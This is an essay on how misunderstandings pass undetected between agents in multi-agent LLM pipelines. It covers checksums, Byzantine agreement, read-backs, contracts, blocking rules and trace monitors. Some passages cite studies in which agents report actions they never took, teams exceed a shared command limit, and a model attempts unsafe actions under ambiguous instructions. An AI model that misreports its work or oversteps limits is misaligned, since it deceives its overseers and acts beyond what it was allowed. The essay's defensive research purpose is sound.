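Saltzer and colleagues developed the end-to-end argument from cases like this. According to this argument, some functions can work completely only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. To copy a file safely from computer A to computer B, the program on B should read the finished copy back from its disk, calculate the checksum and send it to A, which compares it with the original's checksum. This comparison covers faults in the network, the memory, the disks and the software. If the checksums differ, the transfer starts again.

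Checks along the way can save a lot of work, though they can't replace the final check. If a network loses 1% of packets, a file of 100 packets arrives complete 37% of the time, and a file of 500 packets less than 1% of the time. Resending only the lost packets takes much less work than resending the whole file.

By this argument, a pipeline should compare the finished order with what the buyer wanted, even if the agents check each handoff carefully. But a company can't redo a purchase as easily as a file transfer, so the final comparison must come before the purchasing agent commits any money. Early checks are also more valuable for purchases than for file transfers because mistakes are harder to undo.

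Saltzer and colleagues say the right design depends on who is at the ends. On a live phone call, the network can let through some damaged sound, because the listener can say "excuse me, someone dropped a glass" and ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. Someone playing a recorded message can't ask, so the recording needs to be accurate. An agent that receives a handoff often can't ask the sender either, so the handoff needs to be accurate too.

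Several other examples in the paper rely on a person as the last safeguard. Losing a call at a telephone exchange does little harm because the caller will probably dial again, and an airline clerk will keep trying until the system confirms or refuses a reservation. Removing the person from such a system also removes its end-to-end check.

A checksum can confirm that each agent received the buyer's exact words, but it can't compare meanings. If the buyer wrote "delivery by Friday", the paraphrase "must arrive by Friday" would fail the check, even though it expresses what the buyer meant more clearly. An agent that read "delivery" as dispatch would still pass if it repeated the original words.

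### Byzantine agreement

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) considers components that send conflicting information. It represents them as generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger, some of whom may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's plan. The paper shows that with ordinary messages this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals.

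Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant reports that the commander said to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders.

With four generals, each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision. If the generals can sign their orders with unforgeable signatures, a lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander, and the two-thirds requirement no longer applies.

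Four generals can fail to coordinate even when none of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander sends the order "attack at dawn" on Monday afternoon. Every lieutenant receives it and passes it on faithfully, and all the versions match. But the commander and one lieutenant have Tuesday in mind, while the other two lieutenants assume the troops need a day to get into position, so they prepare to attack on Wednesday. On Tuesday half the army attacks and loses. The procedure worked as intended, since its purpose was to get everyone to agree on the same words. Signatures wouldn't have helped, because the order was genuine.

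The procedure is still useful when an agent sends inconsistent messages. If a coordinator told one agent that the valves must arrive by Friday and another that they must ship by then, the two agents could discover the discrepancy by telling each other what they had heard. The procedure does not protect against correlated errors, which can exceed any number of faults the designers planned for.

Researchers have begun to test these ideas on language models. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of agents often tolerated more malicious members than the classical limit allows. On school mathematics problems, teams kept their consensus even when up to six of their seven members were malicious. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a lieutenant can't work out the commander's order for himself, whereas an honest agent can solve the problem and recognise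 a wrong answer. The buyer's deadline is more like the order, since an agent can't work it out for itself.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical methods don't fit agents well because they assume that components behave deterministically and can be verified, while an agent's output varies and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Two agents that are working correctly might describe the same order in different words, and a program that counted identical messages would record a disagreement. The survey adds that the methods assume a fixed number of faulty members, but a harmful message can spread and compromise more agents over time.

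How agents reach a consensus can also make their answer worse. In many designs, one leader proposes an answer in each round and the others vote on it. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that such a group may accept a poor proposal from its leader. If the agents in the valve pipeline had voted only on the proposal "order from B", they would never have seen the case for A.

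### Gray failure

A gray failure occurs when a component looks healthy to its monitor but broken to its users. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), which discusses a 2017 paper by Ryan Huang and others, gives the example of a service that responds correctly to test requests from inside its datacenter, even though an overloaded firewall has kept its users from reaching it for an hour.

Ryan Huang calls the key feature of silent faults differential observability, meaning that different observers get different evidence about the same component. His system Panorama turns ordinary components into observers, because a program that depends on a service often detects problems that the official monitor misses.

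A monitor on the valve pipeline would probably have tracked response times, valid formats and completed tasks, all of which were fine. The buyer would have noticed a problem by Saturday. As with Panorama, whoever uses the result would be a better source of evidence.

However, the user has to be able to notice the problem. People behind the blocked firewall know that their requests are failing. The comparison agent used the search agent's list to rank suppliers by price, and the list worked well for that. If asked about the search agent, it would have reported that everything was in order. A warehouse system that was due to receive the valves on Friday would have detected the problem, but only once they were late.

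### Silent data corruption

Some processor cores, the parts of a processor that carry out instructions, sometimes give wrong results with no other symptom. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues found such cores in Google's large fleet of servers and called them "mercurial" in *Cores that don't count* (2021). They estimated that there are a few per several thousand machines (quoted in SRE Weekly, *Issue #273*). Programmers generally assume that a processor either calculates correctly or stops, which the researchers call a fiction.

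One of these cores made a consistent mistake when it encrypted data. If the same core then decrypted the data, the mistake cancelled out and the original came back. Decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. A test that used only the faulty core would therefore have passed every time.

An agent that checks its own work can go wrong in the same way. If the search agent takes "delivery" to mean dispatch and then checks whether B's delivery is by Friday, it will answer yes. Running the check on another core revealed the faulty encryption, but using another agent is less reliable because it may also take "delivery" to mean dispatch.

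Comparing agents' answers can also raise false alarms. Two healthy cores that run the same deterministic program on the same input must produce the same output, so any difference proves that something is wrong. But two agents that both understood the request may still write different answers, so someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

These hardware faults are also extremely rare. Bacon, in *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System*, writes that Google's Spanner database detects or prevents silent corruption several times a week. An unknown number of further errors go undetected. Spanner handles well over a billion queries per second, or more than 600 trillion a week. By comparison, people in the map task misunderstood 1.8% of mentions of landmarks. No one has an equivalent count for working agent pipelines, but their rate is surely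 much closer to the human figure than to Spanner's, so a company can't treat misreadings as rare events.

### When each step is valid and the result is not

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, asks how a team can produce a bad result when each agent's step looks correct, and identifies two ways.

In one of them, the agents lack the information that would settle what to do. Let y be everything the agents can observe, x a possible state of the world, and C(x) the set of actions that are valid in that state. An agent can guarantee a valid action only if at least one action is valid in every state that fits the observation:

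⋂ C(x) ≠ ∅, taken over all states x that would produce y

In the valve order, "delivery by Friday" could refer to either arrival or dispatch. If any order that meets the deadline is valid, A is valid under both meanings, and a cautious agent can choose it. If the order must also be the cheapest that qualifies, only A is valid under the first meaning and only B under the second, so no agent, however capable, can guarantee the right choice from the phrase alone. With k possible meanings, each requiring a different action, even the best guessing strategy has at most a 1/k chance of success in the worst case. Discussion among the agents doesn't help unless one of them gets new evidence.

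Heng tested this with GPT-6 Sol on 40 tasks. Each task contained a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting, and the model had to name the current version. When the last change was hidden, three versions were equally possible, so guessing would be right about 13 times out of 40.

| What the model had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The full log | 40 of 40 |
| Last change hidden, with low, medium or high reasoning effort | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
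| Last change hidden, with a planner and a verifier | 13 of 40 |
| Last change hidden, with a majority vote of five answers | 13 of 39 |
| Last change hidden, with one sentence stating the current version | 40 of 40 |

The model's stated confidence fell from 1.0 to about 0.4 when the change was hidden, so it seems to have detected that something was missing. Claude Haiku 5.5 behaved more like the search agent. In a companion study, it named the version from before the hidden change in 76 of 80 tasks and was wrong every time.

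In the other kind of failure, pieces of work fit together in pairs but not as a whole. Suppose three agents share data about a steel beam. The design agent converts its length from 1 metre to 1,000 millimetres. The fabrication agent converts that to inches, but divides by 25 instead of 25.4 and gets 40. The cost agent converts 40 inches back to metres and gets 1.016. Each figure looks plausible next to the one before it, and the mistake becomes obvious only when someone compares the last length with the first.

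Heng uses a database theorem to say when comparing neighbouring agents is enough to tell whether all the agents' views are consistent. It is always enough if the links between agents form a tree, meaning they have no loops, as in a straight pipeline. If there are loops, each pair of neighbours can agree even though no single state of affairs fits all their views.

In one experiment, separate agents matched terms between pairs of vocabularies, and a program merged their work. The merged work contained hidden conflicts in 9 of 40 tasks. Checking each pair found none of these conflicts, but checking the whole network led the agents to remove them in all nine tasks. The repair was clumsy because every agent in a conflict deleted its own link. The average accuracy score fell slightly, from 0.796 to 0.774. A single agent that could see all the vocabularies left no conflicts.

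Teams of agents can have similar trouble keeping to a shared limit, even when they can see how much of it they have used. Heng gave teams a joint allowance of 20 commands. They exceeded it in all five runs, and still did so in four of five when every agent could see the running total. When the harness refused the twenty-first command, no team exceeded the limit.

These experiments are small, and most use tasks designed to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. The condition for a guaranteed valid action is a mathematical result and doesn't depend on them, but to use it in practice, someone must first list the possible worlds. If the designers of the valve pipeline didn't realize that "delivery" was ambiguous, their list would contain only one world, and the condition would appear to hold.

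Agreement among the agents also doesn't show that the list is complete. In one of Heng's examples, every agent records a budget of $10,000, but an instruction that nobody recorded has cut it to $5,000.

### Exact bits and inexact meanings

Fault tolerance works best when there is an exact standard to compare with. A copied file is correct if every bit matches the original, and a program can check this without interpreting the contents. A request often has no such standard. The pipeline contained only a phrase that imperfectly expressed the buyer's meaning, and some principals haven't fully decided what they want.

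Software engineers know this problem too. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what a system is for, not by its written specification, because the specification may itself contain misinterpretations. Users may discover these only through their consequences, so whether a system has failed can be "subjective and disputable". Saarland University's *Lecture 5 Failures* cites Tang and colleagues' 2023 study of failures between cloud systems, and gives differing interpretations between services as their typical cause. These failures can also occur when the data arrives intact.

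When two programs use different date formats, an engineer can fix the mismatch permanently by choosing one format for both. Agents, however, have to interpret new wording with almost every request.

A company can make part of a request's meaning checkable by writing it as exact data. If the request says that the valves must be on site by 17:00 on Friday, a program can compare that time with the carrier's estimate, and a checksum can detect whether the time was corrupted in the pipeline. But someone still has to translate "delivery by Friday" into that form, and if the planner wrote down a dispatch time instead, none of the later checks would catch the mistake.

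## Checks at the handoff

The valve order went wrong because nobody checked what the search agent took "delivery" to mean. A pipeline can include checks on an agent's interpretation before work starts, when a result passes between agents, or just before the purchasing agent spends money. Each check compares the agent's output with an independent reference, a source that does not derive from that agent. If the two don't match, the company can act before the buyer complains.

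### Read-back

In a read-back, the receiver restates an instruction before starting work, and the sender compares the restatement with the original. Air traffic control has long relied on this. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) covers ten hours of radio traffic from a control centre in Kansas City. Pilots wrongly read back nine of 1,169 clearances and instructions, and controllers corrected seven of those errors. *Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) cites earlier recordings in which controllers corrected 66% of wrong read-backs on average, but only half of those on the frequency for aircraft on the ground. Controllers tend to hear what they expect because more than 99% of read-backs are correct.

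Hospitals have copied the method. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* describes a trial in which laboratories asked people receiving critical results by telephone to repeat them. Read-back revealed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5%). It took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error found.

These figures don't apply directly to agents. All nine errors in Kansas City involved numbers that pilots heard over a radio, whereas a text message normally reaches an agent intact. If the search agent repeats "delivery by Friday", the planner will see a perfect match even if the two agents understand the phrase differently.

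Pilots can also repeat a number correctly without making clear what it refers to. Cardosi and colleagues point out that "Roger 250" could refer to an altitude, a heading or a speed, but "Climbing to 250" can only refer to an altitude. In one incident, a controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270. The pilot answered, "OK, leaving 310 for 270", and the controller thought he was turning from a heading of 310. The pilot was actually descending, and the aircraft came closer to other traffic than allowed.

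The planner should ask the search agent to state what must happen by Friday. If the search agent answered "the valves must leave the supplier", the planner could catch the misreading, provided it knew that the buyer wanted the valves to arrive by then. If the planner had only the buyer's phrase, it would have to send the restatement to the buyer to check.

The sender can also make the mistake. Cardosi and colleagues examined communication errors in 386 incident reports. A group making up 18% of the errors consisted mostly of controllers failing to notice their own mistake when the pilot repeated it accurately. One controller had given a heading of 200 degrees instead of 050. People file these reports voluntarily, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in the air. In a pipeline, if the planner wrongly wrote "must ship by Friday", an accurate read-back from the search agent would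 only confirm the mistake, so at least one read-back has to reach the buyer.

The buyer may not have an answer either. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents questioned a simulated customer and wrote down the requirements for a software system. The customer's side then answered each line with "confirm", "correct" or "can't say". It needed the last option because the customer had left six decisions open, such as exactly when to start and stop timing the system's responses. Liu and colleagues scored the agents before this step, so their results don't show how much this check helped.

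### Separating the readings

A check can expose a misreading only if the possible readings lead to different answers and whoever compares the answers knows enough to tell which is right. The table applies these two conditions to supplier B.

| What the search agent must state | If it reads "delivery" as dispatch | If it reads "delivery" as arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, word for word | "Delivery by Friday" | "Delivery by Friday" |
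| Whether B meets the deadline | True | False |
| What must happen by Friday | The valves leave the supplier | The valves reach the site |

Asking the search agent to repeat the instruction fails because its answer would be the same under either reading. Its true-or-false answer would depend on the reading, but the planner doesn't know B's dates, so it can't tell which reading the agent used. Only the last question shows the planner how the search agent understood the deadline.

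A company can also avoid the word "delivery" by asking for the dispatch date and the arrival date separately. For supplier B, these are Friday and Tuesday, no matter how the search agent reads that word. If the company knows that the buyer meant arrival, a program can compare Tuesday with the deadline and reject B. For supplier A, both dates would meet the deadline, so the misreading would stay hidden but wouldn't harm that order.

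For the same reason, a street address could separate the two customers in the retail test by Zhao and colleagues when their shared name and postcode could not. The choice of check also affected privacy. When the lookup showed every match, earlier agents changed the wrong account in 4.2% of conversations with users who knew their street, down from 12.9%, but revealed the other customer's data in 30.1%. When the lookup hid part of each address, wrong-account changes fell to 0.9%, but in nearly two-thirds of conversations agents named the other customer's street when asking which address was right. Requiring a matching street address avoided both problems.

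### Typed fields and contracts

A typed field accepts only a certain kind of value, such as a date or a number. A contract adds rules about those values, for example that the arrival date must not be later than the deadline. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing contracts between agents, points out that a well-formed message can still break a rule about prices or authorisation. In the valve order, "meets_deadline: true" passes the type check because "true" is a permitted value. An arrival date of Tuesday also has the right type, but it breaks the contract's rule because it is later than the deadline.

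This rule compares the arrival date with the buyer's deadline. The arrival date should come from the supplier's or carrier's data, preferably through a program, because a search agent that confused the two dates could enter Friday in the arrival field and the entry would pass the check.

Contracts can also limit who may act. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends that each handoff name the owner of any decision that changes something, and that other agents only return proposals. If the purchasing agent could only propose supplier B, there would be time to check the arrival date before anyone placed an order.

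Handoff checks add very little computing overhead. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) reports that, in tests of one protocol, adding a contract increased a message from 972 to 1,497 bytes, and checking its deadline and budget took less than a millionth of a second. Most of the effort goes into deciding which fields and rules to use.

Structured handoffs can improve results considerably, but we can learn little about misunderstanding from the evidence. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compared plain pipelines of three models with versions that validated each answer and passed it on in a consistent format. On programming questions, accuracy rose by 16 to 36 percentage points in the five pipelines that ended with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. It changed by less than one point in the three that ended with Gemini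 2.5 Pro, which answered 99% of the questions correctly on its own. On logic questions, the changes ranged from −0.1 to +3.8 points.

All the questions were multiple choice, which leaves little room to misread a request, so the gains probably came from models making better use of earlier answers. Barrak puts the cost at two to three times that of a single model, presumably largely because the system runs three models instead of one.

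### What agent protocols check

Two common standards for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects them to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets them send one another tasks and results. Both define the form of a message. For example, an MCP tool can require a date called "delivery_date", and a program can reject a request if the date is missing or malformed. But the tool's author can explain what "delivery" means only in an ordinary-language description. The agent has to interpret that description, and the program doesn't check the date against it.

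A general protocol could hardly do more, because the meaning of "delivery" depends on the business. Traders have partly solved this with Incoterms, a set of standard terms published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Under the term FCA, delivery happens when the seller hands the goods to a carrier, while under DAP it happens at the destination. A company can put such a term in its messages, but its agents still have to choose the right one.

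Some gaps in the protocols would be easier to close. Zhao and colleagues note that MCP has no standard field for marking a tool call's result as incomplete. They had a language model examine the code of 418 lookup tools. Among the result-limiting tools from MCP servers and agent toolkits, about two in five gave no sign that more records might exist. Nearly all of them returned at least ten records before stopping, so the risk is smaller than with a tool that returns only one.

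In the 1990s, researchers tried to define what agents' messages mean by developing two languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, in which each message carried a label such as "inform" or "request". FIPA-ACL defined these labels by the sender's mental state. To "inform" another agent of something, the sender had to believe it and intend the receiver to believe it too. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that outsiders can't verify what an agent believes, so they can't tell whether it is using the language correctly. He proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create.

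Under Singh's approach, a search agent that reports that B meets the deadline commits itself to a claim that others can check against events. This suits language models well because nobody has to decide whether they have beliefs. But a commitment to "delivery by Friday" is as ambiguous as the original request. The search agent could claim to have met it when the valves left the supplier, so the wording of the commitment also has to distinguish shipping from arrival.

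### Constraint lists and source records

A constraint list contains the principal's requirements and travels with the task. At each step, an agent or program marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown and gives its evidence. Comparing each handoff with the original list reveals requirements that an agent has dropped.

Agents drop requirements even when their job is to collect them. Liu and colleagues counted 4,122 requirements that the simulated customer disclosed across 15 models, and 874 (21.2%) never reached the agent's final document. In one run, Grok 4.7 recorded 82% of the requirements but left out the limits on response time, which were crucial to whether the customer would accept the system. The overall count is approximate because a language model produced it, and people agreed with its labels only 71–82% of the time.

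A list gives less protection against misreading. Every agent in the valve pipeline could mark "delivery by Friday" as met even if one of them had misread it. In one run by Liu and colleagues, a 12-hour limit on computing time for model training survived the handoffs, but the program running the jobs also applied it to the final tests, and the pipeline skipped one of them. The entry should have stated what the limit covered.

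*RunAgent* (2026) describes a system in which, before a plan starts, a language model lists the conditions that a correct result must meet. If such a model had the repair schedule, it might turn the buyer's phrase into "on site before Saturday". Without the schedule, it could just as easily write "dispatched by Friday", and the list would pass that mistake to every later agent. One of the handoff methods that Chen and colleagues compare adds a signature to the list, but a signature can only show that nobody has altered the requirements since, so it wouldn't reveal a requirement that was wrong from the start.

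A source record links a claim to its source document, the relevant entry and the time an agent retrieved it. The search agent could have cited the entry "dispatch date: Friday" in the supplier's quotation as evidence that B meets the deadline. Anyone comparing this with the buyer's requirement could then see that the deadline was for arrival, not dispatch. A link to the whole quotation would be less useful, because a later agent might never open it.

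Source records help expose invented figures and outdated tables. They don't help if the source is wrong, or if the supplier's own entry just reads "delivery: Friday". Each record adds a line or two of text, and checking it takes another lookup.

The record must also be exact and current. *ContractBench* (2026) uses 33 tasks to test whether agents keep items returned by tools, such as temporary web links, unchanged and use them before they expire. Similarly, if a carrier's arrival estimate was valid only until Wednesday noon, a later agent needs to know that before relying on it.

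### Rules that block an action

A deterministic rule is a small program that checks a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested four such rules in simulated airline customer service. The booking tools accepted any well-formed request, even a cancellation that broke the airline's policy. As a result, 78% of the failures they observed with GPT-4o mini produced no error message. The rules read the booking database before each change and blocked requests that violated the policy.

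With GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The estimated chance of completing a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

In one task, the customer gave false information to get a cancellation. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the rules, and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation rule relied on the database, so the customer's false information didn't affect it.

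A rule can also block valid requests. The cancellation rule's 161 blocks were all correct, but 40 of the baggage rule's 42 were mistakes. On retail tasks, where the tools already refused forbidden changes, a similar set of rules did not help. Agents succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without the rules and 37 with them. The drop was largely due to a bug that blocked requests agents had already corrected.

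*Look Before You Leap* (2026) defends this kind of check by arguing that an agent can recover from an unnecessary block but may not be able to undo a silent error. That is a good reason to accept some false alarms, provided the agent has another way to proceed. In one airline task, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed all five times.

Blocking an action can also reveal that an instruction was unclear. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes tests of a model in 24 episodes with normal instructions and 24 with ambiguous ones. The model attempted no unsafe actions under normal instructions but 37 under ambiguous ones. One set of rules blocked all 37. The model then completed 13 of the ambiguous episodes, and people had to take over the other 11. The model also used about four and a half times as many tokens in the ambiguous episodes.

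For the valve order, a rule could block any purchase if the carrier's estimated arrival is later than the buyer's deadline. This would have stopped the order from B regardless of what the search agent had written. But as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, such rules can't resolve an ambiguity in the policy they enforce. Someone must already have decided that the deadline refers to arrival.

### Comparing the outcome with the world

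Outcome reconciliation compares an agent's report with what actually happened. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and *Veritas* (2026) points out that only the database shows whether the booking was cancelled. In the system in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a step counts as done only if it has a valid receipt, such as a tool result with the current work-order number, regardless of whether the agent says it has finished.

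Some commands ask for confirmation before they act. If the agent has no way to answer, the command may skip the action and still return a success code, according to *RECEIPT* (2026). A checker that reads only that code would record the action as complete, so it needs to look at what changed.

In the valve order, B's confirmation would show 500 valves for $9,400, as the purchasing agent reported. The carrier's booking would show that they arrive on Tuesday, and comparing that with the repair schedule would reveal the delay. If B allows cancellations until dispatch, the pipeline may still have time to switch to A. If the comparison isn't made until Saturday, it can only explain the loss. Under the end-to-end argument, reconciliation is needed as the final check, and Singh and Pawar's results show that earlier checks are also useful.

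### Ambiguities that nobody foresaw

All these checks depend on someone knowing what to check for. *Maat* acknowledges that its system can reject only violations that someone has encoded as rules, and no designer can list every ambiguous phrase a buyer might use.

Designers can instead start by listing the ways a purchase can go wrong, which are far fewer. The goods might be unsuitable, too few, too expensive, too late or in the wrong place. A designer who hasn't noticed that "delivery" is ambiguous can still require an arrival date, because late goods are an obvious problem.

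This is harder for unusual tasks, but an agent can write the contract when the task arrives. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), one agent writes a new contract for each data-processing job, specifying, for example, which values are permitted and whether a step may remove rows. However, that agent may misread the request, and supplier B would pass a contract requiring "dispatch by Friday". The agent is more likely to get the deadline right if it can see the repair schedule.

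A pipeline can also show the principal a concrete result before acting. It could tell the buyer that A's valves arrive on Thursday for $10,100, and that B's leave on Friday and arrive on Tuesday for $9,400. The buyer would probably see the problem even if no designer or agent had realised that "delivery" had two meanings. A message that gave only the prices would not reveal it. Some misreadings will still get through, for example if the valves have the wrong thread and the message doesn't mention threads.

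### Structured messages and ordinary language

Structured messages are easier to check, but they can leave out things that matter. A buyer might write, "Friday, though Monday morning is fine if it saves a lot." A single deadline field can't express that. Most order forms also wouldn't have a field for "the repair starts on Saturday", which would have helped the search agent choose the right reading. Barrak likewise attributes some small losses in accuracy to strict handoffs that gave later agents less flexibility.

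Air traffic control is moving some routine instructions, such as changes of radio frequency, from speech to text. Lennertz and colleagues expect this to prevent errors caused by accents or fast speech, and to let pilots reread instructions. They note that controllers can still send the wrong instruction and pilots can misread instructions.

It makes sense for agents to put the values that decide an irreversible step into fields and to keep the principal's own words and reasons beside them. A program can use the fields to check the order, and later agents may notice from the text that a field is wrong. If the deadline field contains a dispatch date but the text mentions a repair on Saturday, the pipeline should stop and ask the buyer.

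### When a check is worth its cost

Running every check on every handoff would be wasteful. Hospital staff face the same difficulty with read-backs. *Introducing standardized “readbacks” to improve patient safety in surgery* reports a survey of 92 surgical staff. Doctors and nurses rated the time read-backs take as a significant barrier, and many found it hard to decide which communications needed one.

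*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) gives a mathematical answer: a check has value only if its result could change the decision. Let p be the chance that an agent is relying on a false premise, θ the loss from acting on it, and κ the cost of not acting. Suppose the check gives the right answer with probability r. If it confirms the premise, the chance that the premise is false falls to

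p<sup>+</sup> = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If θp<sup>+</sup> is still greater than κ, the agent should hold back whatever the check shows, so running it is a waste.

In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a $4,300 misreading gives an expected loss of $860. If holding the order to ask the buyer costs $100, the pipeline should ask. A check that is right 90% of the time could lower the chance of a misreading to 2.7%, but the expected loss would still be $116, more than the $100 it costs to ask. The check therefore has no value here, because the pipeline should ask the buyer whatever the result.

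If the check were right 95% of the time, a confirmation would lower the expected loss to $56, and the pipeline could order without asking. The average cost per order, including orders it still had to hold, would fall from $100 to $66, so the check would be worth up to $34. If a misreading would cost only $50, the 90% check would be worthless for the opposite reason. The expected loss would be about $35 even after a failed check, so the pipeline should place the order anyway.

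## Signals from watching the agents

Most checks at a handoff require something extra from the agents, such as a restatement or another field to fill in. A monitor can avoid this by reading the trace as they work and looking for signals, which are observable quantities that differ, on average, between sound handoffs and misunderstood ones. It might also notice an ambiguity that no designer listed. But a signal is weaker evidence than a failed check. An arrival date after the deadline proves that an order is wrong, but the agents may have understood a phrase correctly even if two models read it differently.

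### Comparing independent readings

The most promising signal is a difference between separate readings of the same message. A monitor could look for one as follows:

1. Copy the message, along with the context that the sender or the receiver had.
2. Give the copy to several models, preferably from different developers, and ask each to restate the instruction as concrete actions. No model sees another's restatement or the receiver's answer.
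3. Apply each restatement to the options the pipeline has found.
4. Raise an alarm if the restatements lead to different outcomes, and ignore differences in wording.

For the valve order, one model might write "buy from the cheapest supplier whose valves reach the site by Friday", and another "buy from the cheapest supplier that ships by Friday". The first leads to supplier A and the second to supplier B, so the monitor raises an alarm. If both suppliers' valves would arrive by Thursday, both restatements would lead to B, and the monitor would not raise an alarm. Comparing outcomes instead of wording keeps the number of alarms manageable, because two models rarely choose the same words. The monitor has to wait for the quotations before it can compare outcomes, but it can still do so before the purchase.

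Collecting more readings helps only if the models disagree. If each of five models has an independent 5% chance of taking "delivery" to mean arrival, their readings will differ 23% of the time. Models tend to share misreadings, so the true figure is probably lower.

The full procedure is a proposal, but Zhu and colleagues tested its central idea on the map dialogues, in which the giver and the follower have different maps. A model worked out twice which landmark a mention referred to, once from the giver's map alone and once from the follower's map alone. Different answers counted as a warning. The test used 200 mentions, including 43 misunderstandings, 13 of which the speakers corrected within the next five mentions. Comparing the two answers flagged all 13, both with GPT-5 and with the smaller Gemma 4 31B. When the models saw both maps at once, GPT-5 flagged 12 and Gemma flagged five.

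These results are encouraging but limited. The 13 cases are the ones people later repaired, so they are the least silent of the 43. The score also doesn't count false alarms, and a monitor that flagged every mention would have found all 13 too.

### One viewpoint or both

Zhu and colleagues also report that models were better at detecting when the follower had not understood a landmark if they saw only the giver's map rather than both maps. They tested GPT-5, Qwen3.6 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 mentions of landmarks. In half of these, the landmark appeared twice on the giver's map, and the follower had misunderstood it or not yet identified it. In the other half, the landmark was the same on both maps and both people had understood it. The models' F1 scores, which combine the share of cases found with the share of flags that are right, were 0.47 to 0.69 higher with the giver's map alone.

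That gap is large on a scale from 0 to 1, but the models were answering different questions. With both maps, they had to say whether the two people meant the same landmark. With the giver's map, they had to say whether the giver's words could fit more than one landmark on it, which they could do by spotting two vast meadows. The second question tests for ambiguity, and only 43 of the 100 ambiguous mentions were misunderstandings. Flagging every mention of a doubled landmark in the corpus would catch 115 of the 239 misunderstandings (48%), but only 12% of the flags would be right.

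When GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 had both maps in the experiment and missed a misunderstanding, their explanations often listed the two possible landmarks but still concluded that the speakers agreed. A monitor on the valve pipeline should therefore ask a judge more than whether the agents understood each other. For example, it could show the judge the buyer's phrase and B's quotation, and ask which of the two dates "delivery" could refer to.

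### Repeated samples

A monitor can also give the same message to one model several times. If seven of ten readings lead to supplier B and three lead to A, the model is unsure, even if every answer sounds confident. Entropy puts a number on the spread, where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of readings that lead to outcome i:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

Here it is 0.88 bits. An even split between two outcomes would give 1 bit, and ten identical readings would give 0.

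Repeated sampling needs only one model, but it can't reveal a confident mistake. The search agent might well have taken "delivery" to mean dispatch ten times out of ten. Repeated sampling is still a proposal for detecting misread handoffs, and a related measure has performed poorly. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perplexity, a measure of uncertainty based on the probabilities a model gives to words, could locate the step where a run went wrong. Perplexity scored 14 out of 100, while asking the same small model directly scored 21. Repeated sampling could do better because it compares the outcomes of several readings, which perplexity doesn't do.

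### Reversals and oscillation

Agents that agree on something and later disagree may never have meant the same thing. A monitor can look for this, or for an answer that goes from A to B and back. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre and colleagues found an oscillating consensus in 28.7% of failed debates and 14.4% of successful ones. The labelling probably exaggerates this gap, as with the study's other comparisons.

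In the map dialogues, such reversals were much more common for doubled landmarks (38.9%) than for identical ones (9.9%). But there were many more identical landmarks. Of the about 222 reversals that the published rates imply, only 42 concern doubled landmarks, while 93 concern identical ones, which people almost never misunderstood. A monitor that flagged every reversal would therefore raise most of its alarms about landmarks that weren't doubled. It would also have to infer from the conversation when the speakers agreed, whereas here GPT-5's annotations supplied that information.

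A reversal also requires someone to change course. The search agent gave one answer about supplier B and kept to it.

### Changes in scope and missing questions

Tasks legitimately change as they pass between agents, so a monitor should look for changes that nothing in the trace explains. It can compare the quantities, dates, prohibitions and permissions in each handoff with those in the previous handoff and in the principal's request. If "by Friday" becomes "by Monday" and no message from the buyer explains it, the monitor should try to trace the source of the new date.

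Researchers have found such changes in failed teams, including the scope distortion that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, but using them to raise alarms while agents are working is mostly a proposal. False alarms are likely to be common because dividing a task narrows its scope on purpose. For example, a comparison agent may receive only prices because an earlier agent has already dealt with the deadline. The signal would also have missed the misunderstanding in the original valve order, because the buyer's phrase reached the search agent unchanged.

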